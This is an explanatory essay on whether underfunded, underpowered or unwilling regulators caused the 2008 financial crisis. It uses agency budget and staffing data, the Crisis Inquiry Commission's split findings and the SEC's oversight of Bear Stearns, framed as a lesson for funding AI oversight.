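# Did underfunded regulators cause the 2008 financial crisis, and what does the answer mean for overseeing AI?

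## The dispute over 2008 and how to test it

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 was a worldwide banking panic that began with losses on American home loans. It peaked in September 2008, when several of the largest financial firms in the United States failed or nearly failed within weeks, and a deep recession followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the crisis, reported that about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by early 2011.

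Many people blamed the crisis on deregulation, saying that lawmakers and officials had removed rules or declined to extend them to new kinds of business. Others answered that most of the rules were still in force and most of the agencies still at work, but without the money, staff or political backing to do their job. The two diagnoses call for different remedies. An agency that can't afford to enforce its existing rules needs more money before new rules will help much, though a bigger budget also does little if the agency's leaders don't want to use it. Governments now face the same choice as they decide what powers and how much money to give the people who oversee artificial intelligence.

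### From bad loans to a panic

American house prices kept rising until 2006, which hid bad lending. A borrower who fell behind could sell the house or borrow more against it. Lenders made loans with almost no down payment, often without checking incomes, and sometimes with monthly payments so low that the debt grew. Many lenders planned from the start to sell the loans to Wall Street firms, which pooled them and sold investors claims on the payments, a process called securitisation. The economist Arnold Kling points out in *The 2008 Financial Crisis* that lenders that sold their loans earned fees only on the loans they approved.

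When prices stopped rising, borrowers defaulted. The firms that held the securities had little room for losses because their leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was high. A firm with $30 of assets for each $1 of capital is insolvent once those assets lose a little over 3% of their value. The big investment banks also borrowed much of their money overnight, so they needed their lenders to renew the loans every day.

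In 2008 the lenders stopped renewing their loans because they could not tell which firms held the worst securities. This was a run, but with financial institutions rather than ordinary depositors withdrawing their money. Bear Stearns, an investment bank, had to sell itself in March. On 7 September the Treasury took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. The insurer AIG had sold guarantees on about $80 billion of mortgage-related securities, and its customers demanded collateral that it could not raise. Banks hoarded cash, and lending to ordinary businesses shrank.

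### Who was watching

According to *Financial Regulation* (2009), a study by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state agencies shared the work of financial regulation in the United States. None was responsible for assessing risk across the entire financial system. A bank's charter, the licence under which it operates, largely determined which agency examined it. The main agencies in 2007 divided the work as follows, according to Eubanks (2010), *Federal Financial Services Regulatory Consolidation*, and the agencies' funding records.

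| Agency | What it oversaw | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System; companies that own banks | Its own income |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks | Charges on those banks |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Federally chartered savings institutions ("thrifts") and their parent companies | Charges on those firms |
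| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | State-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System; deposit insurance | Insurance premiums from banks |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets, brokers, investment advisers and funds | Industry fees, up to a sum that Congress voted |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and options markets | Taxpayers, through a sum that Congress voted |
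| Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The two companies, up to a sum that Congress voted |
| State agencies | State-chartered banks, insurers, mortgage companies and other lenders | Usually charges on those firms |

The right-hand column complicates any simple account of underfunded regulators, because only the SEC, the CFTC and OFHEO depended on an appropriation, the sum that a legislature votes to an agency, usually each year. OFHEO could collect from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only the amount Congress had voted, which was $66.0 million in the 2008 fiscal year. The federal bank regulators set their own annual budgets, according to the Atlanta Fed. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report* for 2007 lists no money from Congress and attributes 90% of the agency's income to charges on thrifts and their parent companies.

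So "underfunded" must mean different things at different agencies. At the SEC it could mean that Congress gave the agency too little money. At the OCC or the OTS it would have to mean that the agency charged banks too little, perhaps because a bank that disliked its fees or its examiners could switch to a different charter. The Commission criticized this freedom to choose a regulator, calling the result "a race to the weakest supervisor".

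### The rival explanations

The Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, but only its six Democratic members endorsed the report it published in January 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Three of the four Republicans, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and vice-chairman Bill Thomas, wrote a joint dissent. The fourth, Peter Wallison, dissented separately.

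The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and often described it in terms of deregulation. It condemned "more than 30 years of deregulation and reliance on self-regulation" and called a 2000 law a turning point. That law kept federal and state regulators from regulating over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a mortgage security defaults. AIG's guarantees were contracts of this kind.

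Yet on the same page the majority rejected the idea that regulators had been powerless. It wrote that they had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it", and that they could have asked for power where they lacked it. If regulators had these powers, the removal of powers cannot fully explain the crisis. Both explanations can be true, for different agencies and markets, but the majority never said how much of the crisis each one explains.

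A shortage of money hardly figures in those conclusions. The majority uses the phrase "lack of resources" once, but about Moody's, a private credit rating agency that was earning record profits at the time.

The case that budgets mattered is clearer in political argument, where it is usually mixed with other complaints. In *Deregulation by a Different Name*, published in 2011 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Pat Garofalo argued that conservatives had repealed safeguards, appointed regulators "who had little to no interest in actually regulating", and squeezed budgets while the financial industry was growing very fast. He noted that the SEC's budget fell between 2006 and 2007, and the CFTC's between 2002 and 2003. He was writing during a fight over the next budget, and he used the phrase "deregulation by defunding" for House Republicans' refusal to give the two agencies extra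 money to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 reform law.

Two single-year cuts are weak evidence about the years before 2008, because they don't show how much work each agency had or what it would have done with the missing money. Garofalo's second charge also weakens his third, since a larger budget would have gone to the same appointees who he says ignored their agencies' missions. Representative Scott Garrett, the Republican whom Garofalo was attacking, had found it "troubling" that agencies which had failed should receive more authority and more money. His objection has some force if the agencies lacked the will to regulate, but very little if they failed because they lacked money.

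Another group of critics holds that government did too much, or did the wrong things. Wallison blamed government housing policy, and complained in RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011) that his colleagues had written a narrative and not an account of causes. Kling argues more broadly that regulation encouraged banks to move into highly rated mortgage securities, which they could do without breaking any rule, by requiring far less capital against those securities than against mortgages the banks made and kept. But Kling doesn't belong entirely to this group, because he also faults the Federal Reserve for making little effort to stop abusive lending. He faults Congress too, for the derivatives law of 2000, which left the oversight of firms such as AIG to insurance and bank regulators who lacked an important resource, the expertise to see the danger.

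Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, the three joint dissenters, argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that it was too simplistic to blame the crisis on either too little or too much regulation. They listed ten essential causes, starting with a flood of cheap capital from China, other developing countries and the oil exporters. Their best argument is that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia also had housing bubbles, and that large firms failed in Germany, Iceland and the United Kingdom, in many cases under stricter rules than the American ones. They asked how Alan Greenspan's dislike of regulation at the Federal Reserve could explain the failures of bank regulators across Europe.

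This is a serious problem for any purely American explanation, whether it blames repealed laws or Congress's underfunding of regulators, but it does not clear the supervisors. The dissenters themselves attributed the reckless lending of Countrywide, a large mortgage company, and the failure of AIG partly to "ineffective regulation and supervision". Their ten causes include firms piling up the same housing risk and holding too little capital while relying on overnight loans, both of which examiners are supposed to notice. Thomas (2011), in *Testimony before the House Committee on Financial Services*, described the ten causes as "individually necessary and together sufficient". If each one was necessary, a supervisor who had stopped the firms from running on so little capital would have prevented the crisis, wherever the cheap money came from.

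Because the Commission's verdicts divided along party lines, relying on the evidence its staff gathered is safer than relying on its members' votes. Even the joint dissenters praised the staff's investigative work.

### Authority, resources and will to act

Much of this dispute comes from using "regulation" to mean several things. In the narrow sense, regulation is the written rules that firms must follow. Supervision is the continuing work of examining individual firms and pressing them to correct weaknesses. A country can have many rules but little supervision.

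A 2010 paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, *The Making of Good Supervision: Learning to Say "No"* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, often cited as Viñals and Fiechter), argued that good supervision needs both the ability and the will to act. Ability covers legal authority, adequate and stable funding, a clear strategy, sound internal decision-making and good working relations with other agencies. Will depends on a clear mandate, independence from politicians and industry, accountability to the public, skilled staff, and enough distance from firms to avoid capture, in which regulators come to serve the interests or share the outlook of the firms they oversee.

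For the dispute over 2008 it helps to split ability in two. That gives three separate questions to ask about any agency:

- **Authority:** what did the law allow it to see, demand, forbid or punish?
- **Resources:** did it have the money, staff, expertise and data for the work?
- **Will to act:** were its leaders ready to use what they had?

OFHEO is an example of a gap in authority that more money would not have closed. GAO told Congress in 2008 that the agency lacked key legal powers it needed to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac safe.

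A simple product makes the relation between the three easier to see. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

*expected penalty = chance of finding a problem × chance of acting on it × penalty the law allows*

For the most part, a regulator's resources affect its chance of finding a problem, its will affects the chance that it acts, and its authority affects the size of the penalty. Suppose a bank can gain $15 million by breaking a rule. Examiners have a 20% chance of noticing, the agency acts on half of what it finds, and the law allows a fine of $100 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million, so breaking the rule is profitable. If the agency hires enough examiners to raise the chance of noticing to 40%, the expected penalty rises to $20 million and breaking the rule is no longer profitable. In this example, the agency was underfunded, and more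 money solved the problem.

If a different person takes charge and acts on only one finding in a hundred, the expected penalty with the original staff is $200,000. The extra examiners raise it to $400,000. Even examiners who noticed every breach would raise it only to $1 million, and the bank would carry on breaking the rules. If the law allows no penalty, the expected penalty is zero at any budget. If an agency punishes everything it finds, under a strong law, but has only a 1% chance of finding a breach, the expected penalty is also at most $1 million.

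The formula leaves out a good deal. Most supervision works through private pressure on managers, not fines. The factors also affect each other. Skilled staff appear on both of the IMF's lists, since an examiner who can't follow a bank's risk model will find it hard to spot a flaw in it and harder to overrule the people who built it. Some of what looks like timidity may therefore be a lack of expertise, which money can buy. The formula also works only if the rule forbids the right thing. If Kling is correct that the capital rules steered banks towards mortgage securities, perfect enforcement of those rules would not have helped.

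After bank failures in the United States and Switzerland in March 2023, Adrian, Moretti and colleagues (2023) returned to this distinction in *Good Supervision* and argued that effective supervision still depended on will and ability.

### What would count as evidence

If a shortage of money caused the crisis, there should be evidence of examinations that agencies skipped or delayed for lack of staff, budget requests that Congress cut, and dangers that nobody at the agency knew about. Agencies with more money for each firm they oversaw should have caught more, and agencies that received more money later should have improved. A budget that grew every year would not refute this explanation, because the work was growing too and the money could still have been too little for it. A well-staffed agency that tolerated the same risks as an understaffed one would be strong evidence against it.

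If regulators instead had the power to act but didn't use it, agency files should show that examiners saw the problem and the law let them act, but their superiors declined. Agencies that set their own budgets should have failed about as badly as agencies that depended on Congress for funding. Proof that officials tried to act, and that a court, a statute or a lack of money stopped them, would weaken this explanation.

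The claim that deregulation caused the crisis needs evidence of a specific change in the law, or a specific refusal to extend it, and of losses concentrated in the firms and products that escaped control as a result. A repeal that came before the crash was not the cause if the firms that failed did so through business that was just as legal under the old rules. The argument that government was excessive or misdirected needs similar evidence that losses were concentrated in the loans that housing policy promoted or the securities that capital rules favoured.

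The joint dissenters' common global causes imply that countries with very different laws and agencies should have suffered alike. IMF staff gave a reason to doubt this. They observed that most countries operated under broadly the same standards but supervised in different ways, and the IMF (2010) summarised their paper as finding that the skill of a country's supervisors influenced how well that country came through the crisis. If countries that took in the same cheap capital under similar rules had very different crises, then supervision, or something that goes along with it, made a difference.

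Lack of money and lack of will are the hardest causes to tell apart. An agency head who distrusts regulation may ask for a small budget and get it, so the agency looks underfunded in its accounts even though the shortage began with the head's own reluctance. Officials who can't afford a long lawsuit may say they decided not to sue because of the merits of the case. The most useful cases are therefore those in which one thing differed and the rest stayed roughly the same, such as a bank that moved from one supervisor to another, an agency that got more money under the same law, or two countries that applied the same rules with different degrees of effort.

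## What regulators had to spend before the crisis

Federal spending on financial regulation rose before the 2008 crisis, which at first sight suggests that neither Congress nor the agencies themselves had underfunded oversight. *Meltdowns and Myths* (Gattuso 2008), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation a month after Lehman Brothers failed, reported that spending by federal finance and banking regulators other than the SEC had risen from about $2.0 billion in 2000 to almost $2.3 billion in 2008, after inflation. The SEC's had risen from $357 million to $629 million. The paper also reported that total staff had stayed close to 16,000. The libertarian Cato Institute used similar figures in 2009 to argue that recent years had put more "regulators on the beat".

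Both took their numbers from the regulators' budget, a data series that *Regulatory Agency Spending Reaches New Height* (de Rugy and Warren, 2008) had just updated. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began the series in 1977, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center now maintains it. It counts everything an agency spends on regulation, including money from fees, so it covers the bank regulators as well as the agencies that depend on Congress for funding.

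**Spending in millions of 2000 dollars, by fiscal year**

| Agency | 1990 | 2000 | 2007 | 2008 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 314 | 382 | 523 | 619 |
| OTS | 305 | 159 | 187 | 220 |
| FDIC | 583 | 660 | 494 | 574 |
| Federal Reserve | 297 | 616 | 644 | 642 |
| All finance and banking regulators | 1,598 | 1,965 | 2,065 | 2,294 |
| SEC | 189 | 357 | 716 | 629 |
| CFTC | 44 | 62 | 85 | 94 |
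| OFHEO | none yet | 18 | 54 | 56 |

The fifth row includes some smaller agencies, such as the credit union regulator, but not the SEC, the CFTC or OFHEO, which appear under other headings in the series.

### Checking the claim

Gattuso copied the spending figures correctly, but the increase depends heavily on the choice of 2008 as the end year. Finance and banking spending rose by $329 million between 2000 and 2008, and $229 million of that came in the last year. From 2000 to 2007, it rose by 5%. The 2008 figures were estimates, and that fiscal year began in October 2007, when house prices were already falling and lenders had already made the loans that went bad.

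For the SEC, by contrast, De Rugy and Warren's estimate was too low, so Gattuso had a stronger case than he knew. They expected the agency to spend $740 million in 2008, before adjusting for inflation, but the SEC's *Budget History* (2025) shows that it committed $905 million. That is about $770 million in 2000 dollars, more than double what it committed in 2000.

He could also have cited OFHEO, which oversaw Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its spending tripled between 2000 and 2007 and its staff grew from 87 to 230, yet the government had to take control of both companies in 2008. It is hard to blame OFHEO's failure on a shrinking budget, though the failure doesn't prove that its staff were idle, because the agency still lacked important legal powers.

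The claim about staff is the weakest of the three.

**Full-time equivalent staff, by fiscal year**

| Agency | 1990 | 2000 | 2007 | 2008 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 3,216 | 2,920 | 2,954 | 3,078 |
| OTS | 3,250 | 1,254 | 974 | 1,104 |
| FDIC | 4,960 | 4,236 | 2,858 | 2,976 |
| Federal Reserve | 2,636 | 3,718 | 3,519 | 3,519 |
| All finance and banking regulators | 15,308 | 13,310 | 11,637 | 12,113 |
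| SEC | 2,130 | 2,841 | 3,465 | 3,568 |
| CFTC | 527 | 556 | 437 | 465 |
| OFHEO | none yet | 87 | 230 | 262 |

Gattuso's figure of "close to 16,000" is right only if it includes the SEC, which brings the total to 16,151 people in 2000 and 15,681 in 2008. The total looks steady because the SEC's 22% growth between 2000 and 2007 partly offset a 13% decline at the finance and banking regulators. A securities lawyer at the SEC is no substitute for a bank examiner, so adding them together hides that decline, which is the part of the record that best supports the underfunding explanation.

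The Cato Institute noticed the fall in staff at the bank regulators but attributed it entirely to the FDIC, which had finished dealing with the bank failures of the early 1990s, and to the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which needed fewer people to clear cheques. The second reason is doubtful, because the series is supposed to count regulatory work and clearing cheques isn't regulation. Neither reason explains the fall at the OTS, which lost 280 of its 1,254 staff between 2000 and 2007. The OCC, which Cato offered as an example of "significant increases", grew by 1% over those years, or by 5% from 2000 to 2008 if the estimate for 2008 is right.

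### The SEC's feast after a famine

The SEC was short of money long before the 1990s. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*, Congress cut the agency's funding in the early 1950s, and inspections fell from more than 1,000 a year in the late 1940s to about 700 in 1953. In 1969 the SEC's New York office had ten examiners for 2,000 member firms. Many brokers then went bankrupt, partly because they couldn't process their own paperwork. Congress responded by voting extra money for inspections, and something similar happened three decades later.

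The SEC's staff barely grew in the late 1990s while the stock market boomed. The SEC's *Frequently Requested FOIA Document* (2009) lists 2,705 full-time equivalent staff in 1995 and 2,840 in 2000, a rise of 5%. The GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) reports that more than 1,000 people, about a third of the staff, left between 1998 and 2000, and that 280 posts were vacant in September 2001. GAO had concluded that the SEC's modest growth was not enough for its workload.

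GAO also found that the SEC tended to base its budget requests on the previous year's appropriation rather than on what it needed. A small gap between what an agency requested and what Congress gave it therefore doesn't show that the agency had enough money.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 and the telephone company WorldCom in July 2002, both after large accounting frauds. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and authorised $776 million for the SEC in 2003. The agency had first asked for $466 million for that year. It raised its request to $769 million, and Congress appropriated $716 million, 45% more than the year before.

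The SEC couldn't spend all the money it had for 2003. It committed $619 million, which left $97 million. GAO's report puts the unspent sum at $120 million, although a spending table in the same report implies about $96 million, and Compliance Week put it at $100 million. The agency created 842 jobs with the new money, but most were still empty at the end of the year, when it had 782 vacancies in all.

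The SEC seems to have been slow to fill its vacancies because its funding and hiring powers came late and accountants were scarce, not because it had more money than it needed. The president signed the budget in February 2003, more than four months into the fiscal year, and until then the agency was running on temporary funding. A law that let it hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competitive process came only in July. Companies needed accountants to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Act's new auditor oversight body was recruiting them too. By March 2004 the SEC had filled 328 of the 782 vacancies. The division that reviews company filings had filled only 56 of its 193.

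The unspent money is good evidence that an agency needs time to turn a larger budget into a larger staff. It does little to show that the SEC was well funded. Congress let the SEC carry the money over, and by 2005 the agency had 3,851 people, more than ever before.

The growth then stopped. Congress gave the SEC $888 million for 2006 and $882 million for 2007, a cut of less than 1% and the one Garofalo complained about. Staff fell much faster, to 3,465 in 2007, 10% below the peak two years earlier, because each employee was costing more. The SEC committed about $230,000 per employee in 2005 and $253,000 in 2007, including pay, rent, computers and all other expenses.

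Higher costs per employee also explain why the SEC's inflation-adjusted spending doubled between 2000 and 2007 while its staff grew by only 22%. In 2002 the SEC gained the power to match the pay of other federal financial regulators, and it used some of the new money to do so. Its technology budget rose from $47 million in 2002 to $120 million in 2004, most of it for maintenance and basic equipment. The Cato Institute's statement that most of the added budget went to additional staff is hard to reconcile with its own figures, in which spending rose 76% and staff 26%.

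Demand for the SEC's attention seems to have grown as its staff declined, though the evidence is odd. The agency counted about 299,000 complaints, tips and referrals in 2004 and almost 1.6 million in 2007. The count then fell to 615,000 in 2008, the worst year for markets since the Depression, so it probably doesn't track misconduct very closely.

### Two agencies that shrank

The FDIC's staff shrank much more, mostly because there were fewer failed institutions to deal with. It had 22,586 employees in 1991 and 4,570 in 2006, according to its own statistics. The early figures include the Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary body that sold off the assets of savings institutions that had failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. There were 271 bank failures in 1991 and none in 2005 or 2006, so the FDIC had little reason to keep thousands of people whose job was to handle failures.

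But the decline continued well after the clean-up ended. Between 2000 and 2006 the FDIC lost another 29% of its staff, while the deposits it insured grew from $3.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion. Its staff fell from about 2.1 to 1.1 employees per $1 billion of insured deposits. Some of the people who left were probably working on old failures rather than examining banks, but de Rugy and Warren's narrower count of FDIC staff also fell by about a third between 2000 and 2007.

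Congress didn't impose this, because insurance premiums from banks paid for the FDIC. When banks began to fail again, the agency's spending rose by $217 million to $1.23 billion in 2008, according to its *2008 Annual Report*. If the FDIC had too few examiners in 2006, it was probably because its leaders thought it had enough.

The CFTC is the best example of an agency that Congress kept too small. Its staff fell from 567 full-time equivalents in 1999 to 437 in 2007, while the number of contracts traded each year on the markets it oversaw rose from 614 million to almost 3.1 billion. The number of contracts per employee therefore rose from about 1.1 million to 7.1 million. Yet the agency's spending grew by 37% after inflation between 2000 and 2007, on de Rugy and Warren's figures, so its budget alone would have given a misleading picture of its capacity.

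Its leaders made the same complaint before and after the crash. In June 2008, acting chairman Walter Lukken told a Senate committee that trading volume and the number of products had both grown by 500% in a few years (*Written Testimony of Acting Chairman Walter Lukken*, 2008). A later chairman, Gary Gensler, testified that the agency had about as many staff as at its creation in 1975, although the futures business had grown from $500 billion to $22 trillion (*Testimony by Gary Gensler*).

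Congress set the CFTC's budget, so both men had a reason to make the shortage sound as bad as possible. Some of the extra volume was also easier to watch, since trading had moved from shouting in a pit to computers that record every order. The bigger problem for the underfunding explanation is that the 2000 law had put AIG's guarantees outside the CFTC's authority. Another 200 people would have improved the agency's oversight of oil and wheat futures, but not of AIG.

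### One budget, several yardsticks

Whether a budget is big enough depends on the work it has to cover, which can be measured in several ways. Between 2000 and 2007, the combined spending of the four main bank regulators (the OCC, the OTS, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve) rose from $1,817 million to $1,848 million in 2000 dollars, while their combined staff fell from 12,128 to 10,305.

Over those years the number of insured banks and thrifts fell from about 9,900 to 8,500, mostly through mergers, while their assets grew from about $7.5 trillion to $13 trillion. The face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from about $95 trillion to almost $600 trillion, according to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Prices rose by about 16%, so $13 trillion in 2007 was worth about $11.2 trillion in 2000 dollars. Dividing the regulators' spending and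 staff by each of these measures gives very different results.

| Bank regulators, 2000 to 2007 | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| In total | up 2% | down 15% |
| For each bank or thrift | up 18% | down 1% |
| For each dollar of bank assets | down 32% | down 43% |
| For each dollar of derivatives | down 81% | down 84% |

Spending per bank rose from about $184,000 to $217,000, while spending per $1 million of bank assets fell from about $242 to $165. Both calculations are correct, but the first supports Heritage and the second supports its opponents.

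Each yardstick rests on an assumption about what makes supervision hard. Counting banks treats a village bank and Citibank as equal amounts of work. When two large banks merge, the count goes down by one, although the new bank may be harder to understand than the two old ones. A $400,000 loan doesn't take twice as long to check as a $200,000 loan, as measuring by assets would imply. A housing bubble also inflates the assets of every mortgage lender, so part of the apparent decline in capacity reflects only the rise in house prices. But that rise was itself a danger that examiners should have been looking at, so leaving it out would also be wrong.

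The derivatives figure is the most dramatic in the table and the least reliable. A contract's face value is usually far more than anyone can lose on it, and two contracts that cancel each other out are both counted. Most of the 8,500 banks had few derivatives or none. For the handful of big dealers, though, derivatives may be a better guide to the supervisors' work than anything else in the table.

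Whether regulators' staffing rose or fell before the crisis depends on the starting year. Finance and banking regulators had 24% fewer staff in 2007 than in 1990 and 13% fewer than in 2000, but 22% more than in 1980. The year 1990 fell in the middle of a wave of bank failures, so staffing in almost any later year looks low by comparison, while 1980 came just before a decade in which examiners were notoriously scarce.

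Of these measures, the ratio of staff to bank assets is probably the most useful for 2008, because the losses came from large, complicated balance sheets rather than the number of banks. It suggests that the bank regulators' capacity fell well behind their work while their budgets rose slowly. But these agencies set their own budgets, so any shortage can't be blamed on Congress refusing to fund them.

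### The price of people who understand finance

Adjusting budgets for inflation also misses the cost of hiring people with finance skills, which rose much faster than prices in general. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2012) compared pay in finance with pay elsewhere from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990, people in finance earned about the same as people with similar education in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more than their counterparts elsewhere.

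A regulator that paid its specialists the ordinary wage for their education would have matched finance's pay in 1990. By 2006 it would have offered two-thirds as much, and top executives in finance earned three and a half times what comparable executives earned elsewhere. If an agency's budget for specialists grew by 20% after inflation while their market wage grew by 50%, it could afford a fifth fewer of them (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8), even with its budget at a record high.

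In the VoxEU column *Are bankers paid too much*, the two economists argued that the pay gap made it "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly-skilled financial workers", and that this helps explain why oversight failed both before the crash of 1929 and before 2008. Finance also paid unusually well in the years before 1940, so the timing fits.

"Impossible" is too strong, because financiers were overpaid, according to the same column. If part of their pay was not a reward for skill, a regulator could have found capable people in other fields for less. Keeping them would have been harder, since a few years of examining banks would have made them valuable to banks. As the theory predicts, the SEC lost a third of its staff in the boom years of 1998 to 2000. SEC officials told GAO that the power to raise salaries helped with recruiting, though the agency was still losing accountants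 to private firms two years after getting it.

The bank regulators are also a problem for the theory. They paid better than the SEC for years, until a new law in 2002 let the SEC raise its pay to the level of the other federal financial regulators. If pay explains most of the failure, the bank regulators should have understood the dangers better than the SEC did.

### Where the people were

It is hard to judge from the SEC's total of 842 new posts how well it was preparing for a particular crisis. The agency put 275 of them into examinations, 194 into enforcement and 175 into reviewing company filings. That was a sensible response to Enron. Sarbanes-Oxley required the SEC to review every public company at least once every three years, or about a third each year, but it reviewed only 23% in 2003.

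The SEC gave only 34 posts to its Division of Market Regulation, which began supervising the largest investment banks in 2004. The division had 31 vacancies in both September 2003 and March 2004. GAO criticised the SEC for allocating all these posts before updating its strategic plan, which the SEC approved only in July 2004.

Two former SEC lawyers told Compliance Week in 2004 that the agency would always have to choose which cases to pursue. Joaquin Sena thought it was already big enough. Even with half as many problems, he said, "the SEC still couldn't get to them all." Richard Sauer thought a regulator with limited resources should pick cases that would change behaviour across the industry. If they were right, adding 20 people to the right division, under a director willing to listen to them, would have mattered more than adding 400 elsewhere.

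De Rugy and Warren warned that their series measures what agencies cost, not what they produce. The OCC had almost exactly as many staff in 2007 as in 2000, but the budget records don't show how many of them were examining mortgage lending, what they found, or whether their superiors acted on it.

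## What official inquiries found, agency by agency

After the crash, congressional investigators and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, read the regulators' files. From these they could learn what examiners had noticed and what their superiors did about it, which budget records don't show. At most of the agencies they studied, somebody had noticed the danger.

### The SEC and the investment banks

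Until 2004 the SEC supervised only the broker-dealers inside the big Wall Street investment banks, which are the subsidiaries that trade securities. No federal agency supervised the parent companies. The SEC then created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which let it examine each firm as a whole. Five of the firms that joined had no other main supervisor: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. By late September 2008 Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill had agreed to sell themselves to banks, and the other two were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

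The fullest account of the programme is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that Senator Charles Grassley requested after Bear Stearns collapsed. Inspector General H. David Kotz led it, with advice from the finance professor Albert Kyle.

Membership was voluntary. A firm that joined could use mathematical models to calculate how much capital its broker-dealer needed, though the effect of this change on leverage is disputed. In return, the parent company let the SEC examine its books and agreed to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than their full value. It also had to hold enough cash and liquid assets to last a year without unsecured loans. Firms also had reason to join because the European Union restricted American securities firms in Europe unless an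 American regulator supervised the entire group.

About 13 monitors, working in teams of three, followed the firms through meetings and financial reports. Seven more people, two in Washington and five in New York, inspected the firms, and their office had no head. The five firms had more than $5 trillion of assets (Barth, Caprio and Levine 2014, *Misdiagnosis*), or about $250 billion for each of these 20 people. The four main bank regulators had one employee for every $1.3 billion of bank assets in 2007. The comparison is crude because the bank regulators' total includes support staff and the examiners of thousands of small banks, but those differences can't explain a gap of nearly 200 to 1.

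Congress did not cause this shortage. The SEC assigned only about 0.6% of its staff to monitoring and inspecting the five firms, and few of the jobs it created after the Enron scandal went to the division that ran the programme. After Bear Stearns failed, the SEC asked Congress for money specifically for the programme and raised the programme's staff from about 25 to 40 (the auditors evidently counted fewer people than the SEC did). By then, the SEC's leaders apparently agreed that the programme had been too small.

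The lack of inspectors slowed the SEC's inspections. In March 2007 SEC chairman Christopher Cox moved responsibility for inspecting the parent companies to the Division of Trading and Markets, which already monitored them. Eighteen months later the division had started three inspections but completed none. A shortage of staff doesn't explain an earlier lapse, however. The SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before finishing the inspections meant to verify their applications, when it could have delayed approval until those inspections were done.

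The auditors' most damaging findings concern what the monitors already knew about Bear Stearns:

- Its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years, and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits.
- It had about $33 of assets for each $1 of capital.
- Its risk managers were short of staff, at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt.

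The division discussed these dangers but didn't make Bear Stearns reduce them. Kyle found no sign that, before March 2008, it had required the firm to raise more capital or even informally pressed it to. The division acted as though it had no right to ask for more capital while Bear Stearns stayed above the 10% minimum, although under the international standards behind that minimum, supervisors are supposed to demand more from riskier firms. The division didn't need extra examiners to discover these problems, but they might have helped it argue with Bear Stearns about them, since a team of three is badly placed to contest a large investment bank's models.

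The audit also points to a flawed liquidity test, a failure that doesn't fit under authority, resources or will to act. Bear Stearns met every capital and liquidity requirement until the week it collapsed. It had to hold $5 billion in liquid assets and had $21 billion in early March 2008. But the SEC's test assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral, and in March lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against safe securities. The firm had seen this risk. From November 2006 it was arranging secured loans in advance and running a more realistic test than the SEC's, checking whether it could get through 60 days of stress without assuming that new secured loans would be available.

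### What the SEC's staff said in reply

The Division of Trading and Markets called the audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers or Bear Stearns executives, that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff, and that he had treated informal notes as official conclusions. It also said the parent companies had no capital requirement, only a duty to report their ratio. It compared the collapse to a fifteen-foot storm surge hitting a ten-foot levee, which its staff had built two feet higher than international standards required.

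Kotz answered that his auditors had talked to the division every week, and sometimes every day, during five months of work, and that the division had left two sets of questions unanswered. He also pointed out that the division had accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

The levee comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks better SEC supervision would certainly have saved Bear Stearns, because firms under other supervisors were failing too. But Kotz did not claim that it would have. He wrote that the audit did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and that he had no specific evidence that any of the programme's defects had directly contributed. The division's reply is weak on the warning signs, because even an informal note can show what its author knew.

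Cox, who welcomed the audit, blamed the SEC's lack of authority. "Voluntary regulation does not work", he wrote, because Congress had never given the SEC power over the parent companies and any firm that disliked the programme could leave. The Commission disagreed, saying that the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices. Cox was right about the law, but he probably exaggerated how easily a firm could leave. A firm that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and, unless it found another American supervisor for the whole group, much of its freedom to operate in Europe. The SEC therefore had some bargaining power, but the auditors found little evidence that it tried to use it.

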